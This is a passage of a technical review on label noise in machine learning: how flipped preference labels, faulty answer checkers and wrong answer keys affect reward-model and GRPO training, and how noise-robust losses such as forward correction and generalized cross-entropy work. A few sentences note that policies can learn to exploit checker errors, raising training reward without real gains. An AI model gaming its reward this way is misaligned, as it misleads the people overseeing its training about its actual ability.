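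In *Two Minds Better Than One*, Zhang, Jing and colleagues (2025) trained one policy on a clean reward model and another on a noisy one. Both reward models had 3 billion weights, but 30% of the labels in the noisy model's training data were randomly flipped. The researchers trained the policies with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning method, and tracked quality with a separate gold reward model. The policy trained on the clean reward model reached a win rate of 74.3%, compared with 48.7% for the one trained on the noisy model. The gold score improved throughout training with the clean model but fell late in training with the noisy one, whose policy also moved further from its starting point.

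The two win rates add up to more than 100%, so the policies weren't compared directly with each other. The paper doesn't specify what they were compared with. In its main experiments, GPT-4 compares each policy's responses with reference answers. If that was also the case here, the noisy policy roughly tied with the reference answers.

A loss this large would have been hard to predict from pairwise accuracy. In the same paper, 3-billion-weight reward models had accuracies on HH-RLHF of 68.1% with no added flips, 66.5% with 20% of labels flipped and 60.0% with 40% flipped. A model with 30% flipped probably lost between two and eight points of accuracy, while the policy trained on it lost 26 points of win rate. This is one comparison at one noise rate, so the exact ratio between the two losses means little.

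The errors already present in HH-RLHF seem to carry over as well. Zhang and colleagues trained one reward model on the half of the pairs with the lowest average loss during training, and another on the full dataset. On harmlessness prompts, the policy trained with the first reward model won 64.3% of its comparisons, and the policy trained with the full-dataset model won 40.3%. On helpfulness prompts, they won 40.7% and 32.0%. But low-loss pairs are also the ones with the clearest difference in quality, so the selection removed difficult pairs along with mislabeled ones.

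### Reward errors that do no harm

Some reward errors are harmless, and some even speed up learning. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, reached this conclusion by working out which responses gain probability during training. In the simplest version of their model, where responses share no features, the logit that sets a response's probability changes at the rate

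π(y) · (r(y) − r̄),

where π(y) is the response's current probability, r(y) is its reward and r̄ is the policy's average reward.

A response with a below-average reward loses probability, so scoring a bad response even lower than it deserves makes little difference. Errors on responses that the policy almost never generates also matter little, because their probability π(y) is close to zero.

A reward error can help training when it lowers the reward of a passable answer. Suppose a policy writes an excellent answer 1% of the time, a passable one 20% of the time and a bad one otherwise, with rewards of 1, 0.8 and −1. The average reward is −0.62. The passable answer's logit grows at a rate of 0.2 × 1.42 = 0.28, while the excellent answer's grows at only 0.01 × 1.62 = 0.016, so training concentrates on the passable answer first. If the reward model wrongly gives the passable answer −1 as well,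 only the excellent answer's logit grows. Shang and colleagues proved that a passable answer can cause an arbitrarily long delay if the excellent one is rare enough at the start. A bad answer that wrongly receives 0.8 can stall training in the same way.

They found a similar effect when they trained Qwen3-1.7B to follow two formatting instructions at once. When one instruction was much easier than the other at the start, giving half the reward for each sometimes taught the model only the easier one, while rewarding only responses that followed both could teach it both. But in some cases, partial credit succeeded where the all-or-nothing reward failed.

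If some errors are harmless, a reward model's overall accuracy should predict its usefulness poorly. Shang and colleagues trained four language models with each of 13 reward models and measured the improvement with a separate gold model. They also devised an adjusted accuracy that doesn't count a wrong ranking as an error if the rejected response still scores below the policy's average. The adjusted measure usually predicted improvement better than ordinary accuracy, but its correlation with improvement stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative.

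These results don't make random noise desirable, because errors help only if they fall on mediocre responses, and random errors are as likely to raise the reward of a bad response as to lower that of a passable one. The proofs also assume a single prompt, a simple kind of policy and exact gradients.

### Checkers that make mistakes

A verifiable reward comes from a program that checks a response, for example by comparing the final answer to a mathematics problem with an answer key or by running the model's code on test cases. These checks can also be wrong. A program that compares text may reject "0.5" when the key lists "1/2", and faulty code may pass a short list of test cases.

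Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a review of 58 studies, describe such mistakes with two rates. The false-positive rate, ρ⁺, is the share of wrong responses that earn the reward. The false-negative rate, ρ⁻, is the share of correct responses that don't. If the reward is 1 or 0, a correct response earns 1 − ρ⁻ on average and a wrong one earns ρ⁺. The difference between them is the signal that training can use:

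J = 1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻.

When a checker flips its verdict with the same probability ε for correct and wrong responses, J is 1 − 2ε, the same factor by which random flips shrink the signal in two-way labels. The review's error rates for three checkers of mathematics answers give these values:

| Checker | False positives | False negatives | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules, on MATH-500 (competition problems) | 0% | 10.4% | 0.90 |
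| Language model, on MATH-500 | 33.6% | 16.2% | 0.50 |
| AceMath-7B-RM, a reward model for mathematics | 2.0% | 39.2% | 0.59 |

False positives and false negatives have different effects on best-of-N sampling. Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models*, considered a checker that accepts or rejects each response. If a share p of responses is correct and the checker never rejects a correct one, then as N grows, the chance of choosing a correct response approaches

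p / (p + (1 − p)ρ⁺).

If 20% of a model's responses are correct and the check passes 10% of the incorrect ones, accuracy cannot exceed 71%, however many responses the model writes. If the check rejects some correct responses but never passes an incorrect one, the limit is 100%, because with enough responses a correct one eventually passes.

False negatives are not always so mild. When both kinds of error occur, the limit becomes

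p(1 − ρ⁻) / (p(1 − ρ⁻) + (1 − p)ρ⁺).

If the checker in the example also rejects half of the correct responses, the limit falls from 71% to 56%.

When errors are random, training can exceed this limit because it selects responses repeatedly. Keeping only accepted responses multiplies the odds that a response is correct by (1 − ρ⁻)/ρ⁺, which is greater than 1 exactly when J is positive. If 20% of responses are correct, with a 10% false positive rate and no false negatives, the odds rise from 1:4 to 10:4, which is the 71% limit. If a policy learned to match those accepted responses exactly, a second round would raise the odds to 100:4, or 96%.

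### Slower learning, no learning or collapse

The same threshold applies to group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the usual training method for verifiable rewards. For each question, the policy writes a group of responses. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward and divides by the standard deviation. The result, called the advantage, determines how strongly training encourages or discourages the response. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, show that the average advantage of correct responses exceeds that of wrong ones by

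J / √(q(1 − q)),

where q is the average reward. They predict that the policy improves when J is positive, drifts without direction when J is zero and unlearns what it knows when J is negative. As long as J is positive, noise should only slow learning, and the policy should eventually reach the same accuracy as with a perfect checker.

Rad and colleagues estimate that learning takes about twice as many steps at J = 0.5. By their formula, the factor of two is exact for symmetric flips on questions that the policy gets right half the time. On questions it gets right 10% of the time, the noise also makes the rewards more varied, which increases the divisor, so the gap in advantage shrinks to a third of its clean size. Noise therefore slows learning more on hard questions.

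The experiment to test the predictions trained Qwen2.5-3B on 10,239 Python programming problems for 1,410 steps, with eight responses per problem. The test results were corrupted at random, and each setting was repeated five times. Before training, the model solved about 12.8% of new problems.

| J | False positives | False negatives | Accuracy after training | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
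| 1 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% | +8.0 |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% | +5.8 |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% | +3.2 |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% | +1.8 |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% | +0.6 |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% | −12.6 |

The direction of change matches the prediction in every row, and the gains are very roughly proportional to J. The collapse at J = −0.1 is surprisingly fast for such a weak signal. Rad and colleagues suggest that a failing policy may write longer responses, which get no reward if they exceed the length limit. This adds false negatives and lowers J further.

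At J = 0.3, false positives did more damage than false negatives. Rad and colleagues say this supports their theory, but the result they cite predicts the opposite, that progress late in training is faster without false negatives. Their formula for the gap in advantage explains the finding better. At the starting accuracy of 12.8%, the average reward q is 4% with only false negatives and 74% with only false positives. Rewards vary less in the first case, so the gap is 2.3 times as large. Groups of eight reduce this difference, because when rewards are rare, many groups contain none and provide no training signal, but the gap is still larger with only false negatives.

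The experiment was too short to show whether noisy runs eventually catch up. Rad and colleagues' theory predicts that they won't if training includes a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The policy then settles where the reward's influence balances the penalty, and a smaller J weakens that influence. Gupta and Joshi describe a study by El Mansouri and colleagues that used such a penalty and a fixed training length. Random flips lowered its models' results by between 0.2 and 30.7 points. Part of this loss may come from leaving out clipping, a standard limit on the size of each update, because restoring it raised the noisy result by about six points in a short test.

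### Flipped rewards and wrong answer keys

Researchers disagree about how much noise this kind of training tolerates. The best-known optimistic result comes from Lv and colleagues (2025), who reversed the rewards for every response to a random share of the questions. According to Gupta and Joshi, Qwen2.5-7B rose from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH-500 with rewards reversed for 40% of the questions, compared with 75.9% without noise. At 50% it failed to learn, as the theory predicts for J = 0.

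The policy kept 95% of the clean improvement, but that figure probably overstates how much of the mathematical learning survived the noise. The starting score of 4.8% suggests that the model often failed to format its answers as expected, and noisy rewards may be enough to teach the format. If so, the 3.8 points lost to noise would be a larger share of the gain from learning mathematics. Tolerance for noise also depends on the model. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when the reward was reversed on 30% of questions, although J was still 0.4.

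How the flips are distributed also matters. In a study by Plesner and colleagues that the review describes, flipping every reward in up to 15% of the groups of responses to the same question kept the best result within two points of the clean one, while flipping the rewards of 10% of individual responses lowered results by 3.0 to 4.7 points. Individual flips probably do more harm because they create differences where none existed. If all eight responses to a question are correct, they earn the same reward, and the group has no effect on training. Flipping all eight rewards keeps them equal, but flipping one makes that correct response look far worse than the rest.

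*Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu and Kang, 2026) disputes a result from Shao and colleagues, who reported that training on entirely wrong answer keys came within 5% of training on correct ones. Shao and colleagues' wrong keys were answers from Qwen2.5-Math-7B that didn't match the official solutions. Zhu and Kang rechecked these answers with GPT-5 Pro, an equivalence-checking program, a second language model and manual inspection, and removed 16.4% of the questions because the supposedly wrong answer was right. Some of those questions had several valid answers, and in others the original check had failed to recognize the same answer in a different format.

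Zhu and Kang then trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the 12,769 remaining questions, all with truly wrong answer keys. It scored 9.0 points lower on MATH-500 than the same model trained on clean data, and 8.5 to 10.0 points lower on two sets of American competition problems. A model rewarded only for putting its answer in a box did as well as the one trained on wrong keys, or better. Given several attempts per problem, the model trained on wrong keys solved fewer than it had before training.

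The loss of 8 to 10 points came from training on data with no correct answer keys. The average loss over five benchmarks rose from 1.5 points at 10% noise to 9.8 at 100%. With half of the keys wrong, GRPO and five variants scored 3.1 to 7.3 points lower than GRPO trained on clean data. At moderate noise rates, Zhu and Kang's losses are therefore close to the 3.8 points that Lv and colleagues found, even though Zhu and Kang call noise destructive and Lv and colleagues call training robust.

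Gupta and Joshi explain the difference between the two results by the type of error. Reversed rewards affect questions at random. The wrong keys in Zhu and Kang's data were the model's own mistakes, so the model already tended to give those answers and earned 149% more reward than with correct keys. Suppose a model answers a question correctly 30% of the time and gives the same wrong answer 40% of the time. If the key marks that wrong answer as correct, training rewards the model's most common mistake and makes the correct answer less likely.

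At a 50% noise rate, however, wrong keys did less harm than reversed rewards. They lowered the score by a few points, while reversed rewards stopped learning completely. A wrong key rewards only one wrong answer to a question, whereas a reversed reward rewards all of them, so with wrong keys correct reasoning still earns more reward on average across the dataset. Longer training can make up for random errors when J is positive, but the model trained on entirely wrong keys peaked after about 200 steps and then declined, while training on clean data kept helping for about 600.

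Even training on answer keys that were entirely wrong didn't push the model's first-attempt accuracy below its starting level. The mistakes differed from question to question, so training on them probably reinforced little beyond the answer format and the model's existing habits. When the keys were instead random whole numbers from 1 to 1,000, accuracy fell 6.7 to 27.8 points below the starting level.

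Human errors in real datasets can also reduce a model's accuracy. Zhu and Kang corrected errors in 372 (62%) of 600 examples from BIRD, a dataset that pairs questions with database queries. They trained five models with 32 to 685 billion weights on each version and tested them on separately corrected examples. The models were 5.7 to 12.1 points less accurate when trained on the original queries. This is better evidence about ordinary annotation errors than the mathematics experiments are, but the noise rate was very high and the training set was small.

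Natural checker errors have had smaller effects in the studies that Gupta and Joshi review. In one, fixing the false negatives of a rule-based math checker raised the final score from 51.8 to 54.5. In another, incomplete programming tests raised the training reward by 8.4 points without changing accuracy on new problems. But even errors that are rare at first can stall or ruin training if the model learns to exploit them.

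### Correcting for the noise

If ρ⁺ and ρ⁻ are known, a simple formula removes the average effect of random errors. It replaces each observed reward r with

(r − ρ⁺)/J,

whose average is 1 for correct responses and 0 for wrong ones. With 20% false positives and 20% false negatives, a reward of 1 becomes 1.33 and a reward of 0 becomes −0.33. With 45% of each, they become 5.5 and −4.5, so a few unlucky errors can swamp the signal.

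The correction has no effect if it is applied before GRPO's normalization, because subtracting the group average cancels ρ⁺ and dividing by the standard deviation cancels J. Gupta and Joshi report that two studies therefore apply their corrections afterward. If the error rates are the same for every question, such a correction mostly makes the updates larger, much like raising the learning rate. It can restore training speed, but it adds no information about which responses were correct.

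Cai and colleagues also developed a correction that needs only the false-negative rate, which it estimates during training by having a small language model recheck about 10% of rejected responses. When they added false negatives that depended on the answer's format, this correction raised the score from 20.4 to 31.2. With real checkers, it gained only 1.2 to 2.8 points over an uncorrected rule-based reward. El Mansouri and colleagues gained up to 6.7 points on mathematics with reward models whose error rates they had measured on labeled examples.

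Zhu and Kang found that the correction based on false negatives didn't help with wrong answer keys, even when they gave it the true noise rate. On the database queries, models trained with it scored 5.1 to 16.3 points lower than those trained on corrected data. A single noise rate for the whole dataset can't fix wrong keys because the key is right for some questions and wrong for others, and the correction strengthens the updates without reversing those that point the wrong way.

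### Improvement from random rewards

Shao and colleagues found that random rewards, which have J = 0 and should teach a model nothing, raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on MATH-500 by 21.4 points. Correct rewards raised it by 29.1 points. Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse, and Qwen's gains largely disappeared on AIME 2025, a newer set of competition problems.

Gupta and Joshi set out three competing explanations for the gains. Shao and colleagues attribute the gains to clipping, which they think amplifies behavior the model already favors, such as reasoning in the style of computer code. This can raise accuracy if that behavior works well on the test.

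Another group points to contamination, meaning that the test problems were already in the model's earlier training data. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct the rest for 54.6% of them, while Llama-3.1-8B could do so for only 3.8%. On a benchmark that couldn't have been in the earlier data, only correct rewards gave stable gains. Contamination explains why the improvement appears mainly on older tests, but not how a random reward brings out what the model has memorized.

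A third group calculates that the bias from clipping is too small to provide a learning signal. It also reports gains from random rewards in models outside the Qwen family and attributes them to the strength of the starting model. The studies used different prompts, models and clipping settings, so the cause of the gains remains unsettled.

The dispute affects the other results too, because 44 of the review's 46 policy-training studies used a Qwen model. Lv and colleagues' comparison used a Qwen model and MATH-500, so some of the apparent tolerance for reversed rewards could come from the same unexplained source. The losses Zhu and Kang found are less doubtful, because they also appeared on competition problems published after the model's release.

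## How do noise-robust losses for classification work?

A noise-robust loss changes how training scores each prediction so that wrong labels affect the model less. Most belong to one of two families. The first, loss correction, uses known error rates to cancel the effect of wrong labels on average. With exact error rates, it can recover almost all the lost accuracy, even when most labels in a class are wrong, but the rates are hard to estimate. The second family needs no error rates and limits how much any one label can influence the model. It works well against random errors but is much less reliable when all the mislabeled examples in a class have the same wrong label.

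### Correcting for a known noise rate

Take two-way labels, +1 and −1, that flip with probability ε, and let ℓ(y) be the loss of a prediction when the label is y. Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues (2013), in *Learning with Noisy Labels*, looked for a corrected loss ℓ̃ whose average over the flips equals the loss on the true label. That gives one equation for each true label:

(1 − ε) · ℓ̃(+1) + ε · ℓ̃(−1) = ℓ(+1)

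(1 − ε) · ℓ̃(−1) + ε · ℓ̃(+1) = ℓ(−1)

Multiplying the first equation by 1 − ε and the second by ε, then subtracting, removes ℓ̃(−1). What remains is the formula for ℓ̃(+1), and the same steps give ℓ̃(−1):

ℓ̃(y) = [(1 − ε) · ℓ(y) − ε · ℓ(−y)] / (1 − 2ε).

Averaging ℓ̃ over the possible flips of a true label y gives ℓ(y), because the terms in ℓ(−y) cancel and the coefficient of ℓ(y), [(1 − ε)² − ε²]/(1 − 2ε), equals 1. The reward correction (r − ρ⁺)/J comes from the same reasoning.

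The price is variance. Suppose a model gives the true label a probability of 90%, so its clean logistic loss is 0.11. The corrected loss then depends heavily on whether the label flipped:

| Noise rate | Weight on the observed label | Weight on the other label | Loss if the label is right | Loss if it is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.13 | −0.13 | −0.17 | 2.58 |
| 20% | 1.33 | −0.33 | −0.63 | 3.03 |
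| 30% | 1.75 | −0.75 | −1.54 | 3.95 |
| 40% | 3 | −2 | −4.29 | 6.70 |

The loss averages 0.11 in every row, but at 40% noise a single flip changes it by 11, five times as much as with the ordinary loss. In the error bound that Natarajan and colleagues prove, the term for the model's flexibility grows as 1/(1 − 2ε) when both labels flip at the same rate ε. For linear classifiers, this term shrinks as 1/√n with n training examples, so offsetting the noise takes 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as much data, the same multiple as before.

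Because of the negative weight, ℓ̃ has no lower limit when ℓ is the logistic loss. It keeps falling as the model becomes more confident in an example's given label, whether or not that label is correct. This does no harm if the model must give similar examples the same answer, because more confidence in that answer also raises the loss on the wrongly labeled examples. But a network that can fit each label separately could keep lowering the loss indefinitely by memorizing the labels.

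When flips are equally common in both directions, an uncorrected model with enough data still gives the right answers. The correction matters more when the rates differ. If annotators label 40% of positive reviews "negative" but never make the opposite mistake, an uncorrected classifier calls a review positive only when the chance that it is truly positive is above 83%. A general version of the formula takes separate flip rates for the two labels. Natarajan and colleagues also prove that a simpler fix works, in which errors on the two labels are weighted differently. In this example, errors on positive labels would get a weight of 0.7 and errors on negative labels 0.3.

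On artificial data with two cleanly separated classes, the corrected logistic loss gave 98.5% accuracy at 40% noise. Accuracy was lower on small real datasets. On 768 diabetes records, it was 76.0% at 20% noise but 65.9% at 40%, about what a classifier would get by always predicting the more common class.

The same researchers misstated the noise rates by up to 40 percentage points, and accuracy usually changed little. This makes sense for symmetric flips, because any assumed rate below 50% still gives the right answer the lower average loss. An error in the rate mainly affects confidence. The model is underconfident if the assumed rate is too low and tends toward overconfidence if it is too high.

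### From one rate to a table

With more than two classes, the correction needs the noise transition matrix T, whose entries are the probabilities that an example of class i is labeled j. *Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise* (Patrini, Rozza and colleagues, 2016) gives two ways to use T.

Backward correction extends the two-way formula by multiplying the list of losses, one for each possible label, by the inverse of T. Suppose 30% of trucks are labeled "automobile" and automobiles are always labeled correctly. The corrected loss for a picture labeled "truck" is 1.43 · ℓ(truck) − 0.43 · ℓ(automobile), while a picture labeled "automobile" keeps its ordinary loss. The corrected loss, averaged over the labels a truck might get, equals ℓ(truck).

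Forward correction leaves the loss alone and adds the noise to the model's predictions. If the model predicts class i with probability p(i), the loss for an observed label j is

−log Σᵢ p(i) · T(i, j).

If 30% of trucks are mislabeled "automobile" and all automobiles are labeled correctly, a model that gives an image a 90% chance of being a truck and a 10% chance of being an automobile implies a 0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 = 37% chance of the label "automobile". When that label appears, the forward-corrected loss is 0.99, compared with 2.30 for the ordinary loss, so the label changes the model's prediction less. With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, minimizing the forward-corrected loss on noisy labels gives the same model as minimizing the ordinary loss on clean labels. The forward-corrected loss is never negative.

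Patrini and colleagues tested both after changing 60% of a class's labels to one similar class. They did this to five of the ten classes in MNIST and in CIFAR-10, and to every class in CIFAR-100.

| Training loss | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy, clean labels | 97.9% | 87.8% | 68.5% |
| Cross-entropy, noisy labels | 53.0% | 57.6% | 17.1% |
| Backward, true table | 93.0% | 75.2% | 36.8% |
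| Forward, true table | 97.3% | 84.5% | 68.4% |
| Backward, estimated table | 67.4% | 66.7% | 18.5% |
| Forward, estimated table | 64.9% | 74.8% | 15.9% |

With the true table, forward correction lost at most about three points, even though the noise was above the 50% limit for confusable pairs. That limit applies when the most common label is taken as the true one. If the table shows that most trucks are labeled "automobile", the true classes can still be inferred from the labels. Forward correction beat backward correction throughout, which Patrini and colleagues attribute either to backward correction's matrix inversion or to its loss being harder to optimize. The CIFAR figures come from single training runs, but the gaps are far too large to be due to chance.

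### Estimating the table

The bottom two rows are closer to what a developer would get. To estimate T without clean labels, Patrini and colleagues first train an ordinary network on the noisy labels. For each class, they find a picture that the network assigns to that class with very high confidence, and they use its predicted probabilities as a row of T. If the most truck-like picture gets 70% "truck" and 30% "automobile", those are the estimated rates for trucks.

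This works only if each class has some examples that clearly belong to it and the network predicts the noisy labels accurately. A network that has memorized its labels would give each one a probability of almost 100%, so the estimated table would show almost no noise.

The method can also confuse two classes whose labels are often swapped. In the CIFAR-10 test, 60% of cats were labeled "dog" and 60% of dogs "cat", so the pictures most likely to be labeled "cat" were dogs, and the estimated table would treat dogs as cats. Cats and dogs make up a fifth of the test images, so this confusion could explain most of the ten-point gap between the true and estimated tables.

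Forward correction with a bad estimate of the label-flip probabilities can be worse than no correction. On CIFAR-100 with 20% symmetric noise, Zhang and Sabuncu found that using the true table of these probabilities raised accuracy from 58.7% to 63.2%, while using an estimated table lowered it to 39.2%. The table for CIFAR-100 has 10,000 entries, which have to be estimated from only 500 images per class.

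Comparing noisy labels with clean ones gives a better table, but real errors don't depend on class alone. Clothing1M contains a million clothing pictures from the web. An estimated 38% are mislabeled, and about 50,000 also have checked labels, which Patrini and colleagues used to estimate the table. Forward correction raised accuracy only from 68.9% to 69.8%, while training on the checked labels alone gave 75.2%. Forward correction followed by further training on the checked labels reached 80.4%, but nobody ran the same second stage after ordinary training, so it's unclear how much the correction contributed.

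A network can memorize noisy labels even when the forward loss uses the true table. Zhang and Sabuncu point out that the loss is still lowest when the network reproduces the observed labels, provided it can fit every label separately and each label most often comes from its own class. Toner and Storkey (2023), in *Label Noise: Correcting the Forward-Correction*, propose a floor on the training loss. For example, with two separable classes and 40% of labels flipped, no model can average a loss below 0.67 on new noisy labels, so a lower training loss means the model is memorizing.

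### Losses that cancel random errors by themselves

Some losses tolerate symmetric noise without knowing its rate. Ghosh, Kumar and Sastry (2017), in *Robust Loss Functions under Label Noise for Deep Neural Networks*, call a loss symmetric if its values for a prediction, added up over all K possible labels, always give the same total:

L(1) + L(2) + … + L(K) = C, whatever the prediction.

If y is the true label, the average loss under symmetric noise is

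(1 − ε) · L(y) + ε/(K − 1) · (C − L(y)) = (1 − Kε/(K − 1)) · L(y) + a constant.

At noise rates below the usual limit of (K − 1)/K, the factor in front of L(y) is positive, so the model with the lowest clean loss also has the lowest noisy loss.

Absolute error meets the condition. Its loss is 2 − 2p(y), where p(y) is the probability the model gives label y, and because the probabilities sum to 1, the total over all K labels is always 2K − 2. Cross-entropy, −log p(y), fails the condition because its total depends on the model's predictions. With ten classes, the total is 23.0 for a model that gives every class 10%, but 41.5 for one that gives a single class 91% and the others 1% each. Label noise therefore adds a penalty for confidence to cross-entropy. With unlimited data, this penalty doesn't change which class the model ranks first, so absolute error's main practical advantage is in how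 a finite network trains.

On MNIST, raising the noise from 30% to 60% lowered accuracy from 91.4% to 58.9% with cross-entropy, but only from 98.9% to 98.0% with absolute error. The theorem extends to class-dependent errors under stricter conditions. The correct label must be more common than any single wrong one, and some model must reach zero loss on clean data.

### Why absolute error learns slowly

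The feature that protects absolute error from wrong labels also slows learning from correct ones. A network turns its raw scores into probabilities, and the loss pushes up the score of the observed label. If p is that label's current probability, the strength of the push is 1 − p for cross-entropy and p(1 − p) for absolute error, with the absolute error loss scaled to equal 1 − p.

| Probability of the observed label | 1% | 10% | 50% | 90% |
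|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Generalized cross-entropy, q = 0.7 | 0.04 | 0.18 | 0.31 | 0.09 |
| Absolute error | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.09 |

Once a network has learned to recognize trucks, it gives a truck mislabeled "frog" only about a 1% probability of being a frog. Cross-entropy then pushes the network toward "frog" almost as hard as it can, while absolute error hardly pushes at all. But with 100 classes, every correct label also starts at about 1%, so training with absolute error makes little progress at first. On clean CIFAR-100 labels, Zhang and Sabuncu found that absolute error never exceeded 38.3% accuracy in 2,000 epochs, while cross-entropy reached 39.9% in seven.

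Their generalized cross-entropy is a compromise:

L = (1 − p^q)/q, with q between 0 and 1.

Generalized cross-entropy loss becomes cross-entropy as its parameter q approaches 0, and absolute error at q = 1. "Generalized Cross Entropy Loss for Training Deep Neural Networks with Noisy Labels" used q = 0.7. After an initial period of training on all examples, a stricter version gives zero gradient to examples whose given label has a predicted probability below 50%.

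Symmetric cross-entropy, from Wang, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *Symmetric Cross Entropy for Robust Learning with Noisy Labels*, adds a second term instead:

L = α · cross-entropy + β · reverse cross-entropy.

Symmetric cross-entropy adds a reverse cross-entropy term to ordinary cross-entropy, but despite its name, it doesn't satisfy the symmetry condition. The reverse term swaps the roles of label and prediction, giving −Σₖ p(k) · log q(k), where q(k) is 1 for the observed label and 0 for the rest. Since log 0 is infinite, a fixed negative number replaces it, and the term becomes a multiple of 1 − p. *A Curriculum View of Robust Loss Functions* (2023) notes that this makes it equivalent to absolute error, up to a constant factor. The ordinary cross-entropy term keeps learning fast but also pulls the model toward wrong labels.

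### Label smoothing

Label smoothing changes the target instead of the loss. It spreads a share α of each label's weight evenly over all K classes, so the observed class gets 1 − α + α/K and each other class gets α/K. With ten classes and α = 0.1, a "truck" label becomes 91% truck and 1% each of the other nine classes.

It's surprising that label smoothing can help, because smoothing by 10% gives the same labels, on average, as redrawing 10% of them at random. It probably helps because the network can no longer lower its loss by becoming extremely confident in any single label, including wrong ones. *A Gift from Label Smoothing* (2022) describes conflicting evidence from a 2020 study by Lukasik and colleagues, which found that smoothing counteracts label noise, and a 2021 study, which found that it flattens predictions too much when noise is high.

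For binary labels, label smoothing puts a positive weight of α/2 on the opposite label, whereas the unbiased correction gives it a negative weight. At 40% noise, the corrected loss is the same as label smoothing with α = −4. Researchers have also tried negative values of α, under the name negative label smoothing.

### Gains under simulated noise

In Zhang and Sabuncu's own tests, generalized cross-entropy beat cross-entropy on CIFAR-10 by 3 points at 20% symmetric noise, 5 at 40% and 10 at 80%. On CIFAR-100, the gains at the same noise levels were 8, 14 and 11 points. These figures are from the epoch that scored best on noisy held-out labels, so the gains are in addition to the benefit of early stopping.

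*Symmetrization of Loss Functions for Robust Training of Neural Networks* (Lemire Paquin, Chaib-Draa and Giguère, 2026) retested the main losses alongside two new ones. One of the new losses, α-MAE, combines absolute error with a symmetric loss that pushes equally hard on every label, which avoids the slow start. In the table, "pairs" means that 40% of the labels in each affected class are switched to one similar class.

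| Loss | CIFAR-10, clean | 40% | 80% | Pairs | CIFAR-100, clean | 40% | 80% | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 93.5 | 69.7 | 32.6 | 75.4 | 77.3 | 47.8 | 14.7 | 45.5 |
| Absolute error | 88.8 | 84.3 | 47.9 | 58.7 | 16.7 | 7.3 | 2.4 | 5.6 |
| Generalized cross-entropy | 93.5 | 74.3 | 39.9 | 75.3 | 61.4 | 56.4 | 21.5 | 40.2 |
| Symmetric cross-entropy | 93.0 | 87.9 | 22.4 | 76.3 | 76.4 | 48.4 | 11.7 | 44.9 |
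| α-MAE | 92.6 | 88.2 | 62.1 | 77.0 | 74.0 | 65.9 | 29.9 | 42.0 |

No older loss is reliably best. Symmetric cross-entropy gained 18 points at 40% noise on CIFAR-10 but lost 10 points at 80% noise, and it gained almost nothing on CIFAR-100. Generalized cross-entropy helped at both symmetric noise rates on both datasets but lost 16 points on clean CIFAR-100 labels. Lemire Paquin and colleagues tuned each loss at 80% symmetric noise and reused those settings everywhere else, so better tuning might improve the other results.

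Against confusable-pair noise, no loss in the table beat cross-entropy by as much as two points on CIFAR-10, and all of them did worse than cross-entropy on CIFAR-100. The model soon assigns a high probability to a wrong label that is almost as common as the right one, so these losses don't reduce its weight. Knowing how often each class is mislabeled as each other class helps far more. In Zhang and Sabuncu's version of the CIFAR-100 test, cross-entropy reached 42.7% accuracy, generalized cross-entropy 47.2%, and forward correction with the true mislabeling rates 70.8%.

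The learning-rate schedule can matter as much as the loss, so a comparison under a single schedule can make a loss look much better or worse than it is. The table's results come from lowering the rate gradually. When Lemire Paquin and colleagues kept it constant until 95% of the way through training, α-MAE's accuracy on the CIFAR-100 pairs rose from 42.0% to 65.0%, while cross-entropy's rose only from 45.5% to 49.1%. At 60% symmetric noise, the same change raised generalized cross-entropy's accuracy from 46.3% to 58.4%.

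### Gains under human, web and model errors

Wei and colleagues tested several of these methods on the labels that paid workers gave to CIFAR images:

| Loss | CIFAR-10, clean | 9% wrong | About 18% wrong | 40% wrong | CIFAR-100, 40% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 92.9% | 87.8% | 85.5% | 77.7% | 55.5% |
| Forward correction | 93.0% | 88.2% | 86.7% | 79.8% | 57.0% |
| Label smoothing | 94.8% | 91.6% | 89.7% | 82.8% | 55.8% |
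| Negative label smoothing | 94.9% | 92.0% | 90.3% | 83.0% | 58.6% |

Forward correction gained at most about two points, probably because a table of class-to-class rates can't describe errors that depend on the picture. Both kinds of smoothing gained four to five points on the noisy CIFAR-10 labels, but they also gained about two points on clean labels, so part of the benefit is unrelated to noise. The two kinds change the labels in opposite ways yet gave almost the same improvement, which is suspicious. Wei and colleagues say they used the same training procedure for every method, but some other difference between the runs may have contributed.

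The 2026 retest doesn't report human-noise results for cross-entropy, absolute error or the two older compromises. For α-MAE, it reports 81.3% on the 40% set for CIFAR-10 and 59.4% on CIFAR-100. Its CIFAR-10 network was different from Wei and colleagues', so the two sets of CIFAR-10 results aren't directly comparable.

It does compare the older losses on WebVision, a dataset of pictures collected through web searches. Cross-entropy scored 61.2%, generalized cross-entropy 59.4%, and symmetric cross-entropy 68.0%. On text, *Weed Out, Then Harvest* (2025) found that reverse cross-entropy beat cross-entropy by one to two points at noise rates of 20% and 40%. The loss was part of a larger method that had already picked out suspicious labels and had GPT-4o replace them, so it only had to handle the mistakes that remained.

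Labels from a weaker model are harder for noise-robust losses to handle. Burns and colleagues trained strong models on such labels with generalized cross-entropy and found no improvement. Zhang and Sabuncu, who proposed that loss, expected it to work when a network gives correct labels higher probabilities than wrong ones. A strong model that can predict the weaker model's mistakes gives those wrong labels a high probability too, so the loss treats them much like correct ones.

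## Do noise-robust losses for preferences work?

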